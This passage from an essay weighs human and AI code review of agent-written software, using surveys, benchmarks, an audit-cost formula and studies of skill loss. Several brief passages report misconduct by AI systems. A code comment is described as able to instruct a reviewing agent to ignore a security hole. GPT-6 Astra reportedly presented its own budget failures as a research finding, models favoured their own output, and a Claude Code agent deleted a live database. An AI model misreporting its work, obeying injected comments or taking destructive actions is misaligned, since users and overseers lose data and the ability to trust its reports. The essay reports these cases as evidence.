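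Models can also draft the specification. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, 2026), they help write the specification, code and proof from a description of an algorithm, using the verifier's error messages to improve them. This saves much expert labour. But if the model misinterprets the description, all three parts can agree and still be wrong, much like code and tests written by the same agent.

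A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the program. The proof of `Merge` covers one call at a time and doesn't show that two sessions will produce one row. To show that, the engineer would also have to describe the database's behaviour, perhaps in TLA+, a language for specifying systems in which many things happen at once. Brooker (2026) writes that the specifications people give agents are mostly in ordinary words, sometimes with pictures or fragments of code, and rarely include exact statements in languages such as Lean or TLA+.

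Researchers therefore keep testing after the proof succeeds. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) runs verified programs on a separate set of realistic test cases. It also describes writing specifications and proof annotations as the main obstacle to wider use, although Amazon has used Dafny to verify the logic that controls access to its cloud services. For the insurer, a unique constraint is more practical. It guarantees less than a proof, but the database enforces it on every write, whichever program sends it.

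A requester may also find a formal specification no easier to read than the program. The blog Haskell for all argues that a specification precise enough to generate working code reliably ends up resembling code, as the stricter `ensures` clause above already does. Ortiz could say whether a broker's message should replace a number that Ben entered, but would need someone to explain that the clause permits it.

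## Whether human or AI reviewers can keep up

Auditing one pull request for the insurer took both an engineer and Ortiz, plus repeated questions to the brokers. Agents can open pull requests much faster than people can check them this way, so either people read each change less carefully or agents do some of the reviewing.

### A longer queue and less reading

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reports these results from November:

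| What respondents say | Share |
|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer have risen at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools | 50% |
| Pull requests have grown in size | 67% |
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it | 82% |
| They are very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones | 26% |
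| Their organisation relies on agents to review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
| Their organisation has clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code | 14% |

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and the results suit its business. A shortage of reviewers makes automated review attractive, and agents that review their own code make a separate reviewer look necessary. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that product managers used to filter ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineering time was expensive. Now anyone can turn an idea into code, so the filtering has to happen at review.

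InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a similar survey result from October, that the main bottleneck has moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging software, so its sponsor also benefits from the finding.

Activity logs show the same trend. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* covers 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 repositories. The typical pull request grew from 85 lines in 2022 to 124 in 2026. If a team's pull requests grew that much and it also opened 25 percent more of them, its reviewers would have about 82 percent more lines to read. Reviewsaur also sells a review tool, but a line count is harder to slant than a survey question.

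Engineers still approve most of these changes, but many don't fully understand them. In the LeadDev survey, 58 percent said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail. Another 11 percent mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Ortiz's first upsert would have passed that check. In Reviewsaur's data, 62 percent of approvals contained no words, 8.5 percentage points more than in the same repositories in early 2022. A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without writing anything. Approvals that arrived faster than anyone could have read the change were rare, at about one for every 150 pull requests.

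### The argument against human review

Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, thinks having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. In *The End of Code Review*, published in June, Monperrus argues that people approve agents' code because it looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. As agents write faster, the review queue grows and people read more superficially, so mandatory human review delays software without making it much safer.

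Monperrus proposes that a separate agent review the code, and argues that agents can meet each goal of review faster and at larger scale:

- To find defects, an agent can examine the whole file, its history and its tests, with the same care at 3 am as at 9 am.
- To enforce style, it can extend what automatic formatters already do to naming and the proper use of libraries.
- To spread knowledge, it can explain every change more fully than a busy colleague would.

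The fourth goal Monperrus names is the team's shared awareness of how the codebase is changing, but the paper has no separate argument for it. Monperrus concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations through which people learn from each other, and suggests pair programming and mentoring as replacements.

Human review also takes a lot of time. According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on it, and code authors often wait more than a day for useful comments. It may not find many serious bugs. An older study at Microsoft concluded that reviews are mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Monperrus argues that design documents and dedicated architecture reviews protect a system's architecture better than comments on individual changes do, in response to the objection that only people can protect it.

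One of the harder objections to answer is that an attacker could hide an instruction in a code comment telling the reviewing agent to ignore a security hole. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem.

Monperrus also keeps a person involved in some decisions, including those about high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements the agents haven't seen. The last exception could cover a lot of code. At the insurer, the meaning of a blank phone number was such a requirement, and nobody noticed the gap until a test failed. A team can't send a change to a human reviewer on these grounds if nobody has noticed that a requirement is missing.

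*The End of Code Review* contains no new measurements, and much of its evidence is about how well agents write code. For example, it cites agents' high scores on SWE-bench, but maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

### A developer who stopped reading the code

*Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026) describes a similar idea in practice. Martin adopted the rule "I will not read a line of this code", while admitting that it isn't safe to stop reading, and built other checks to compensate.

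Before the agents write any code, Martin sets up guardrails, which are automatic rules that block faults agents often produce, such as duplicated code and meaningless tests. Several models then review each change. One gets only the changed lines, another the whole repository, and a third only the specification. The agents fix what the reviewers find and resubmit the code for review without being told. After release, monitoring has to catch what the earlier checks missed.

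Martin's example is a service that reports live American football scores. Martin would ask whether the scores match the game, whether any credentials leak into the logs and whether replies arrive within 200 milliseconds, have an agent write tests for each, and then try to break the service by using it as a customer would.

Martin still writes the requirements and does the acceptance testing, which is close to how a product manager and engineers divide the work. If this works, it supports the strong version of the product-management argument. But Martin reviewed code by hand for years, and the questions draw on that experience. Someone without it might not think to ask about credentials in logs.

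Using the program as a customer also wouldn't reveal a faulty upsert, so the guardrails, tests and reviewing models would have to catch it. Martin accepts a little more downtime in exchange for speed. That is reasonable for football scores, which the next update corrects, but less so for customer records that stay wrong after the service recovers.

### How many bugs reviewers catch

The best recent evidence for AI review comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026), which introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Agents reviewed the pull request that had introduced each bug, without being told that it contained one. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which were reported later.

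The table shows how often the bug was among a reviewer's top five comments:

| Reviewer | Bugs that people caught before the merge | Bugs that people missed until later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| The projects' human reviewers | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Opus 5 caught nearly two thirds of the bugs that the projects' own reviewers had missed. On average, a review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. The best Claude model's score rose by 24 points between February and July 2026, and several stronger models have come out since, so current agents probably catch more.

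The 50 percent figure for humans results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure how well people review code. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, all of which human reviewers missed.

People did better on maintainability, while agents did better on reliability and on severe bugs. The race in Ortiz's first upsert is a reliability bug, so an agent might well be more likely than a colleague to notice it. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) also found that AI reviews often focus on different aspects of the code than human reviews do.

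Agents' bug detection fell by up to 25.5 percent on 800 further tasks from two very large private repositories. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source projects. To recognise the rest, a reviewer needed to know about other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs.

Most of these researchers work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, the tool they used to run the agents. They still conclude that agents should work unsupervised only on narrow, low-stakes changes.

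Another recent benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), gave much lower figures. It tested eight review agents and Google's Gemini Code Assist on 584 pull requests with known defects. The strongest systems found about a third of the defects, and Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent. The two benchmarks use different bugs and agents, so their scores aren't comparable, but a team can't assume that its review tool will catch 72 percent of its bugs.

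### The cost of false alarms

CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the benchmark checked only whether any of the top ones described the known bug. The others could point out real bugs, make trivial complaints or be wrong. *CR-Bench* (2026), the predecessor of CR-Bench-v2, found that agents that try to report every bug give developers too many unhelpful comments, while agents that report only what they are sure of miss serious faults.

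Yang and colleagues cite two studies of how automated code review affects human reviewers. In an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests, published in 2025, developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. In a controlled experiment, AI-generated reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

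74 percent of LeadDev's respondents always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags, so each false alarm adds to the queue the tool was meant to shorten. False alarms matter less if agents can dismiss them without help.

### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

One answer to missed bugs is to add another reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the second reviewer misses the same bugs as the first. Suppose each catches 70 percent of bugs:

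```
independent errors:  0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09   both miss 9 bugs in 100
correlated errors:   0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24   both miss 24 bugs in 100
```

The first reviewer misses 30 bugs in both cases. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second reviewer catches 21 of those bugs. If the second reviewer instead misses 80 percent of the 30, as in the second line, that reviewer catches only 6 for the same price.

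On CRBugBench, the errors of human reviewers and AI agents are fairly close to independent. Together, the human reviewers and Opus 5 caught 82.1 percent of the bugs, compared with the 86 percent expected if their errors were independent. The human reviewers caught half of all the bugs but only 36 percent of those that Opus 5 missed, so some bugs are evidently hard for both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. With four options per question, guessing randomly among the three wrong answers would produce a match a third of the time.

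Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether reviews by two different models catch more errors than two reviews by the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

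Song also compared a model reviewing its work in the original conversation with the same model starting afresh, and found no significant difference. Starting afresh could keep the reviewer from adopting the author's assumptions, but the fresh reviewer also didn't see the original request, which may have hidden a benefit.

CRBugBench gives little support for mixing models. When another agent merged three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol into one list, the detection rate rose from 57.3 to 60.8 percent. Merging reviews from three different models gave 59.8 percent. But these results don't show how well a model reviews its own code, because the code came from the projects' histories and people presumably wrote most of it. Monperrus and Martin both recommend using different models, which is sensible, but the measured benefit is uncertain.

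A model may also be biased towards its own work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's jobs and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard on any task, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the previous round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token budget so small that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

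These were mostly research tasks rather than code reviews, so they are only indirect evidence. But they suggest a problem for the 47 percent of LeadDev's respondents whose organisations let agents review their own code. If an engineer corrects an agent's upsert and then asks the agent which version is better, its answer may be unreliable.

### Rules that a reviewer doesn't know

Even reviewers who make independent errors can all miss a violation of a rule that none of them knows. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, argues that without a specification, an AI reviewer can compare the code only with the code itself. Zietsman tested this by planting one bug in each of several short functions and having models review each function five times.

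Claude found every textbook bug in every run. It also found a bug with the same leap-year fault as the insurer's refund function, so an AI reviewer would probably have caught what the refund tests missed.

AI reviewers had mixed results on bugs that broke specialist rules. One function swapped the fuel reserves that international aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed this every time, and Claude confidently stated the swapped figures as the official rule. Google's Gemini caught it every time, so a second model from another developer would have helped. Another function broke the medical coding rule that an injury's external cause can't be coded as the main diagnosis. All four AI reviewers missed this in all 20 reviews.

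In an early version of one experiment, the functions' descriptions accidentally stated the rules, so the reviewer could find the bugs by comparing the code with the descriptions. Zietsman had to remove the descriptions to test the reviewer's own knowledge. The experiments were tiny, and Zietsman designed them to support an argument for specifications, but this accident illustrates why writing a rule down helps.

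Those rules were published, but the insurer's brokers may never have written down what a blank means, and an engineer reading the upsert might not know. Only 18 percent of LeadDev's respondents say reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the wider system. But a colleague who has worked with the brokers may remember an earlier problem or know to ask Ortiz. An agent can ask too, if the team gives it a way to and it recognises that something is missing.

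Written statements can also mislead a reviewer. In one CRBugBench task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both gave the code's intended behaviour, which differed from what it actually did. Across all runs, agents opened the file containing the bug 95.6 percent of the time but identified the bug only 56.2 percent of the time, so their main difficulty was recognising the fault. They spent only about 8 percent of their steps running code, which might have exposed some of these false descriptions.

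### Which goals still need a person

| Goal of review | What agents and other tools can do | What still needs a person with context |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce style and conventions | Nearly all of it, once the team has written its rules | Choosing the rules |
| Find bugs visible in the change | Catch many that people miss | Settling doubtful comments |
| Find bugs that depend on the rest of the system | Catch some, but fewer in large private codebases | Supplying facts that aren't in the code |
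| Keep the code maintainable | Find duplication and needless complexity | Judging whether the design suits the team's later plans |
| Check that the change meets its requirements | Compare it with written rules | Noticing a missing or mistaken rule |
| Share knowledge | Explain and summarise each change | Learning the system well enough to question the explanation |
| Make someone answerable | Record who and what checked the change | Answering for the result |

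In some rows, the person with context doesn't have to be an engineer. Ortiz can supply facts about brokers, and a product manager can notice that a requirement is wrong. But in most cases someone has to connect that knowledge to the code. Ortiz, for example, knew that married couples shared email addresses long before anyone realised this mattered to an upsert.

Teams have not agreed on who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. When LeadDev asked, 48 percent chose the person who requested the change and 14 percent chose the person who approved it. The more popular answer would make Ortiz accountable for the race condition in the first upsert, which Ortiz could not have seen.

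Many companies will probably divide code review by risk. CodeRabbit already ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review, and Gill would send changes to payments, permissions and database schemas to the engineer who owns that area. This approach requires knowing which changes are risky, and 68 percent of LeadDev's respondents say their reviewers don't consistently know which need a closer look. Only 22 percent say their organisation tracks defects that reach production, so most of the others have little evidence of whether their human or AI reviewers are keeping up.

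## How reliability changes who can check the code

Companies that divide review by risk have to decide which changes are worth an engineer's time. That depends partly on how often agents make serious mistakes. If those mistakes become rare enough, it may be sensible for a requester to try the program and release it without an engineer's review.

### When an audit pays for itself

The decision about a single change involves five quantities:

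- *p*: the chance that the change contains a serious defect
- *L*: the cost of such a defect once it reaches customers
- *r*: the share of these defects that the requester finds by trying the program
- *e*: the share that an engineer's audit finds, including any the requester would have found
- *c*: the cost of the audit

If nobody audits the change, the expected loss is p(1 − r)L. An audit lowers this to p(1 − e)L but costs c, so it pays for itself when

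```
p × (e − r) × L  >  c
```

Suppose, for illustration, that the requester finds 10 percent of serious defects, an engineer finds 70 percent, a missed defect costs $20,000 and an engineer's audit costs $150. The audit then saves money on average when p, the probability of a serious defect, is above 150 / (0.6 × 20,000), or 1.25 percent.

| Chance of a defect | Cost of a defect | Expected loss the audit prevents | Does a $150 audit pay? |
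|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20,000 | $600 | Yes |
| 1.25% | $20,000 | $150 | Breaks even |
| 0.5% | $20,000 | $60 | No |
| 0.5% | $500,000 | $1,500 | Yes |

At the insurer, untangling a month of duplicate customers might cost $20,000, and leaking policyholders' medical details might cost $500,000. With the same agent and error rate, Ortiz could reasonably release a change alone if it risked only duplicates, but would need an engineer if it risked a leak.

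Better automatic checks have a similar effect to a lower error rate. If an AI reviewer and Ortiz's trial together found half of the defects, and adding an engineer still raised the total to only 70 percent, the threshold would rise to 3.75 percent. So the product-management argument gets stronger as agents improve, but only for software whose failures do little enough damage.

### Ten times as much code

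The formula covers one change at a time, but more reliable agents also tend to produce more changes. Suppose the insurer's agents make 200 changes a month and 2 percent of them, or four, contain a serious defect. Auditing every change is worthwhile, but on average 1.2 of the four defects still reach customers.

Now suppose the agents become ten times as reliable, and the insurer has them make 2,000 changes a month. They still introduce four serious defects a month, but each $150 audit now prevents only $24 of expected loss, so the insurer stops auditing. Although that decision is correct for each change, 3.6 of those defects now reach customers each month, three times as many as before.

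The insurer may still benefit overall, because it also gets ten times as many improvements, but a customer whose claim has gone missing may be worse off. The growth in this example is plausible, since daily changes to Anthropic's main repository grew about twelvefold between May and September 2026.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

The formula also treats e as fixed, although people may find a smaller share of faults as faults become rarer. Psychologists study this by asking people to search for a target, such as a weapon in an image of a suitcase, and varying how often it appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original study, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of searches contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

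*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, reports that researchers have consistently found that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one. They don't seem to get worse at telling a target from its surroundings. Earlier experiments found much the same pattern in radiologists and airport security officers as in novices.

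If an engineer's audit found 50 percent of defects instead of 70 percent, the threshold in the first example would rise from 1.25 to about 1.9 percent. More reliable code could therefore make audits less worthwhile both by leaving fewer defects to find and by making each one harder to notice.

None of these experiments involved reading code, so we don't know how large the effect is there, and it could be smaller. In one experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, people looked for abnormal blood cells. They were more reluctant to report one when such cells were rare, but only if they got feedback on their answers. Code reviewers seldom learn so quickly whether they were right.

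Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, reached a similar conclusion about control rooms in industrial plants. Even highly motivated people can't keep watching something for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge calls monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible" and says automatic alarms have to do it, but someone then has to notice when an alarm stops working. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A mandatory "approve" button probably has the same weakness.

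A possible remedy is to make faults less rare. Wolfe and colleagues inserted short bursts of searches with many targets, and with feedback, between long stretches with few. This made people readier to report targets in the stretches that followed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect has been hard to reduce. Still, a team could, with little effort, try slipping changes with planted faults into its review queue, as long as it removes them before merging. The results would also give the team an estimate of e.

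### Measuring the error rate

A team that releases code without reading it doesn't know p, because the team sees only reported defects. To estimate p, engineers have to audit a random sample of changes, including ones that don't look worth auditing.

The sample has to be fairly large. If p were exactly 1.25 percent and an engineer found 70 percent of defects when auditing, the engineer would find a serious defect in about 0.9 percent of changes. The insurer would need about 340 audits in a row in which the engineer found no serious defect to be 95 percent confident that p was below the threshold. At $150 each, the audits would cost about $51,000.

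An average can also mislead, because an agent that almost never breaks a page layout may still get one upsert in twenty wrong. A new model version also changes p. So does the prompt, because strong models often supply protection when asked. The insurer would do better to sample database writes heavily and page layouts lightly than to estimate a single error rate for all its code.

### Why few people read a compiler's output

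Few programmers read the instructions that a compiler produces from their code. At a conference for AI engineers in late 2025, a researcher from Trail of Bits kept hearing that few would read generated code either. The argument was that some programmers had wrongly resisted the language C because it gave them less control than assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions.

The researcher's reply is that a compiler has to preserve the meaning of the program, and the rules of the programming language define that meaning. If the compiler changes it, the compiler has a bug. A request in English has no such definition. Even a request to translate existing code can be ambiguous, as in this C function:

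```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

Three leading models of the time translated a C function that adds one to an `int` into the obvious Python, `return n + 1`. In C, adding one to the largest possible `int` is undefined, so the program might wrap around to a negative number, crash or do something else, while Python returns a larger number. None of the models caught the difference. A faithful translation depends on what the original programmer expected to happen, which isn't in the code.

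Trail of Bits also objects that models are nondeterministic, so the same prompt can produce different code each time. This seems like the weaker objection to me. A compiler that chose randomly among correct translations would still be safe to use, and generated code stops varying once somebody saves it. Nondeterminism matters more to a team that keeps only the prompt and regenerates the program later, because an audit of the old version doesn't cover the new one.

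Ambiguity is harder to remove, because even a very capable model needs information about what a broker means by a blank. Compilers also benefit from millions of programs passing through the same compiler, so a fault that hurts one user can be fixed for everyone, whereas each generated upsert is new.

Experts do sometimes avoid relying on the compiler. Cryptographic code has to take the same time whatever its input, because attackers can infer passwords from small differences in timing. Most languages have no way to specify this, and until recently there was no good way to make a compiler guarantee it, so developers wrote those parts in assembly. This fits the formula, since the likely harm was high and the compiler's guarantee didn't cover timing.

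One reply to the objections about ambiguity and nondeterminism is that they also apply to human colleagues. A colleague works from vague English and wouldn't write the same program twice, yet people routinely run colleagues' code without reading it. So ambiguity and nondeterminism alone can't rule out trusting generated code.

Colleagues usually know why the existing code is the way it is. In an example from Trail of Bits, a developer's plagiarism-detection tool crashed, and Claude attributed the crash to a function that called itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a Python program's memory for nested calls. Claude rewrote the function and the crashes stopped, but the tool no longer produced any output. The original function had been fine, because its inputs never made it call itself more than a few times. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which the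 developer's Mac treated as the same file.

The tool's author recommends treating a model's output like the work of a junior developer seeing the codebase for the first time. That advice is a year old, and an agent that ran the project's existing tests would have seen Claude's version fail them. But even a better model wouldn't automatically know the history of a private codebase.

### Naming hazards before anyone prompts

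As with the password reset, an engineer can name the hazards in advance instead of reading each change. Suppose Ortiz wants a tool that imports customers from a new broker. Before anyone prompts for it, an engineer has set up three things:

- A database account for such tools that can't write to the customers table directly. It can only call a stored function, which contains the corrected upsert.
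- Standing instructions, a file that every agent reads before it starts. The file says that messages can arrive twice, late or out of order, and that the agent must ask what a blank means.
- A test harness, a program that creates a disposable database and runs the audit's tests on every change that touches customers.

Ortiz's agent reads the instructions and asks Ortiz about any blanks, and Ortiz asks the broker. If the agent tries to bypass the function with a plain `INSERT`, the database rejects it. If the agent decides the table needs a new column, it can't add one, and the request goes to an engineer. Within these limits, Ortiz can prompt fairly safely without knowing what a race condition is. Trail of Bits similarly recommends that, for logins, models connect modules that experts have already verified instead of writing their own.

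Suppose the setup costs $6,000 and raises the share of serious defects caught without an engineer from 10 to 60 percent. If 0.5 percent of changes contain a serious defect and each defect costs $20,000, the setup prevents $50 of expected loss per change and recovers its cost after 120 changes. At that error rate, auditing an individual change costs more than it saves. When reliable agents make many changes, there is therefore good reason to move engineers from reading code to building limits.

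The setup doesn't protect against hazards nobody named. Suppose the new broker gives a departed customer's reference number to somebody else. The upsert treats the new customer's record as an update and replaces the old customer's details, and every test passes. An engineer reading the change might not have thought of this either. But an engineer who samples live records could notice that a customer's name and address had both changed overnight, and add a rule. Bainbridge makes the related point that designers who automate a job leave people with the tasks the designers couldn't think how to automate.

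### When the code can go unread

Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, is generally sceptical of unread code but accepts it in some cases. These include personal software, such as a small tool that automates a chore for its owner, and proofs of concept, which only have to show that an idea could work. They also include throwaway automation whose results a person can easily check, such as a program that produces images. All three tolerate mistakes well. The essay also lists AI used as a weapon, where the attacker deliberately puts somebody else at risk and doesn't care about the victim's losses.

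For other software, Ewerlöf says the effort spent understanding code should depend on how much risk the business can tolerate. Several factors in the essay correspond to L in the formula. A fault does more harm when a program has many users or when one failing part brings down others, and less when something limits its spread or the team notices it quickly.

The size of a project is a poor guide to L. The code of a hobby project can go unread, but only until the project holds something its owner can't replace. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live system as safe to delete, and it erased a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support and admitted he had "over-relied on the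 AI agent". The failure was in the agent's actions rather than in code it had written, but the same point about L applies to generated code.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon's shopping website is at the other extreme. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents there in one week in March. One lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices. According to the Financial Times, an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them.

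Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the error spread further than it should have.

Accounts of Amazon's response also differ. Fortune (2026) reports an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned for more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts could be accurate if the company discussed the rule but never adopted it.

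It is less disputed that Amazon added some safeguards. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "reset" that introduced "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. This roughly fits the formula, under which extra checks go where a fault would do the most harm and other changes can proceed as before.

Amazon says these incidents involved no generated code, so they are little evidence of how often such code fails. If that is right, reading the code more closely might not have helped much, because the fault began with an out-of-date wiki page that looked authoritative. To catch it, someone had to know the page was wrong. Senior engineers are more likely to know such things, but their time is scarce. An engineer at another company told Nolan that work handed to cheaper staff using AI often broke, and that the savings disappeared when a senior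 engineer had to fix it.

### Where future auditors come from

Today's senior engineers learned to recognise faults by writing and debugging code. If junior engineers have agents do both, they may never learn to do this. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment with 52 people who regularly used Python, most of them professional or freelance developers. They did two tasks with Trio, a library that was new to them and helps a program do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o during the tasks, and then everyone took a quiz without AI.

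In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill an auditor most needs. Shen and Tamkin think the gap arose because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone.

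The results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
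| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more eager to learn. The main comparison is stronger because the researchers assigned people at random. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which has no commercial interest in finding that AI impairs learning.

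Later experiments used other tasks and tools, and most found a similar drawback. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a web game. Some used an agent that edited their files, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group finished faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less. All the students then had to extend their games using only the chatbot, and the agent group did little better than the others despite starting from better code.

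*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that students with AI scored 89 percent on a coding assessment, compared with 69 percent for students without it, but did worse on recall quizzes. Right after the session, 48 percent of students with AI could accurately recall a line of code, compared with 85 percent of those without it.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports the experiment closest to an audit. Its 35 participants wrote one short program by hand and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted faults in both programs and in a third that participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5 percent of the faults in the code they wrote by hand, 80 percent in the code they wrote with the model and 66.9 percent in the unfamiliar code.

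Using the model saved about ten minutes of programming and added only half a minute to the search for faults. But each program was a single short function, and participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. An engineer who merges an agent's work without reading it is closer to the third condition.

However, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised later scores on a test taken without AI. The gains were concentrated among people who used the assistant to explain concepts. AI may well be able to train good auditors if learners use it as a tutor and their employers give them time to do so.

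Reviewing an agent's code may not be enough practice. A commenter on Newport's post, an engineer who had recently returned from management, fixed a difficult bug with Claude, spent several days reviewing the fix and got it through a strict code review. A week later, the engineer could barely explain the fix to a manager.

Bainbridge noticed the same problem in 1983, when the people monitoring new automated plants were former manual operators, whose skills later generations couldn't be expected to have. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly each shift or practise on simulators, and thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training because people so rarely had to intervene. Engineers could similarly write some code by hand and look for planted faults. The planted faults would also help counter the effect of real faults being rare.

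If companies don't pay for that practice, audits will get worse and more expensive. Suppose auditors find only 50 percent of defects and, because they are scarce, charge $240. The threshold in the first example then rises from 1.25 to 3 percent. Companies would audit less, so fewer engineers would learn to audit. Each skipped audit would still look reasonable under the formula, which includes only the defects an audit prevents today and leaves out the value of training future auditors.

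### Who can check what

Whoever checks a program must be able to recognise its likely faults. Job titles are a rough guide to who can do this, and the boundaries below will move as agents and automatic checks improve.

| Kind of software | Likely cost of an error | Competent checker |
|---|---|---|
| A personal tool with no access to important data | The owner's time | The owner, by using it |
| A prototype with invented data | A misleading demonstration | The requester |
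| A one-off program whose results are easy to inspect | Running it again | Anyone who knows what the results should look like |
| A page that displays existing customer records | Confused customers, or leaked data if access rules fail | The requester for the content, and an engineer's automatic tests for access |
| An import that uses the approved function and tests | Hours or days of correcting records | The requester, with an engineer auditing a sample |
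| A new upsert, table definition or migration | Weeks of repair, and some data lost for good | An engineer who knows databases, with someone who knows the business |
| Logins, payments and medical details | Theft, leaks and legal claims | An engineer with security experience who knows that system |
| A shared system that millions of people use | Lost sales across the whole company | A senior engineer who knows the system, with a gradual release |
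| Software that controls aircraft, medical devices or power plants | Lives | Specialists in that field, with independent testing and a named person accountable |
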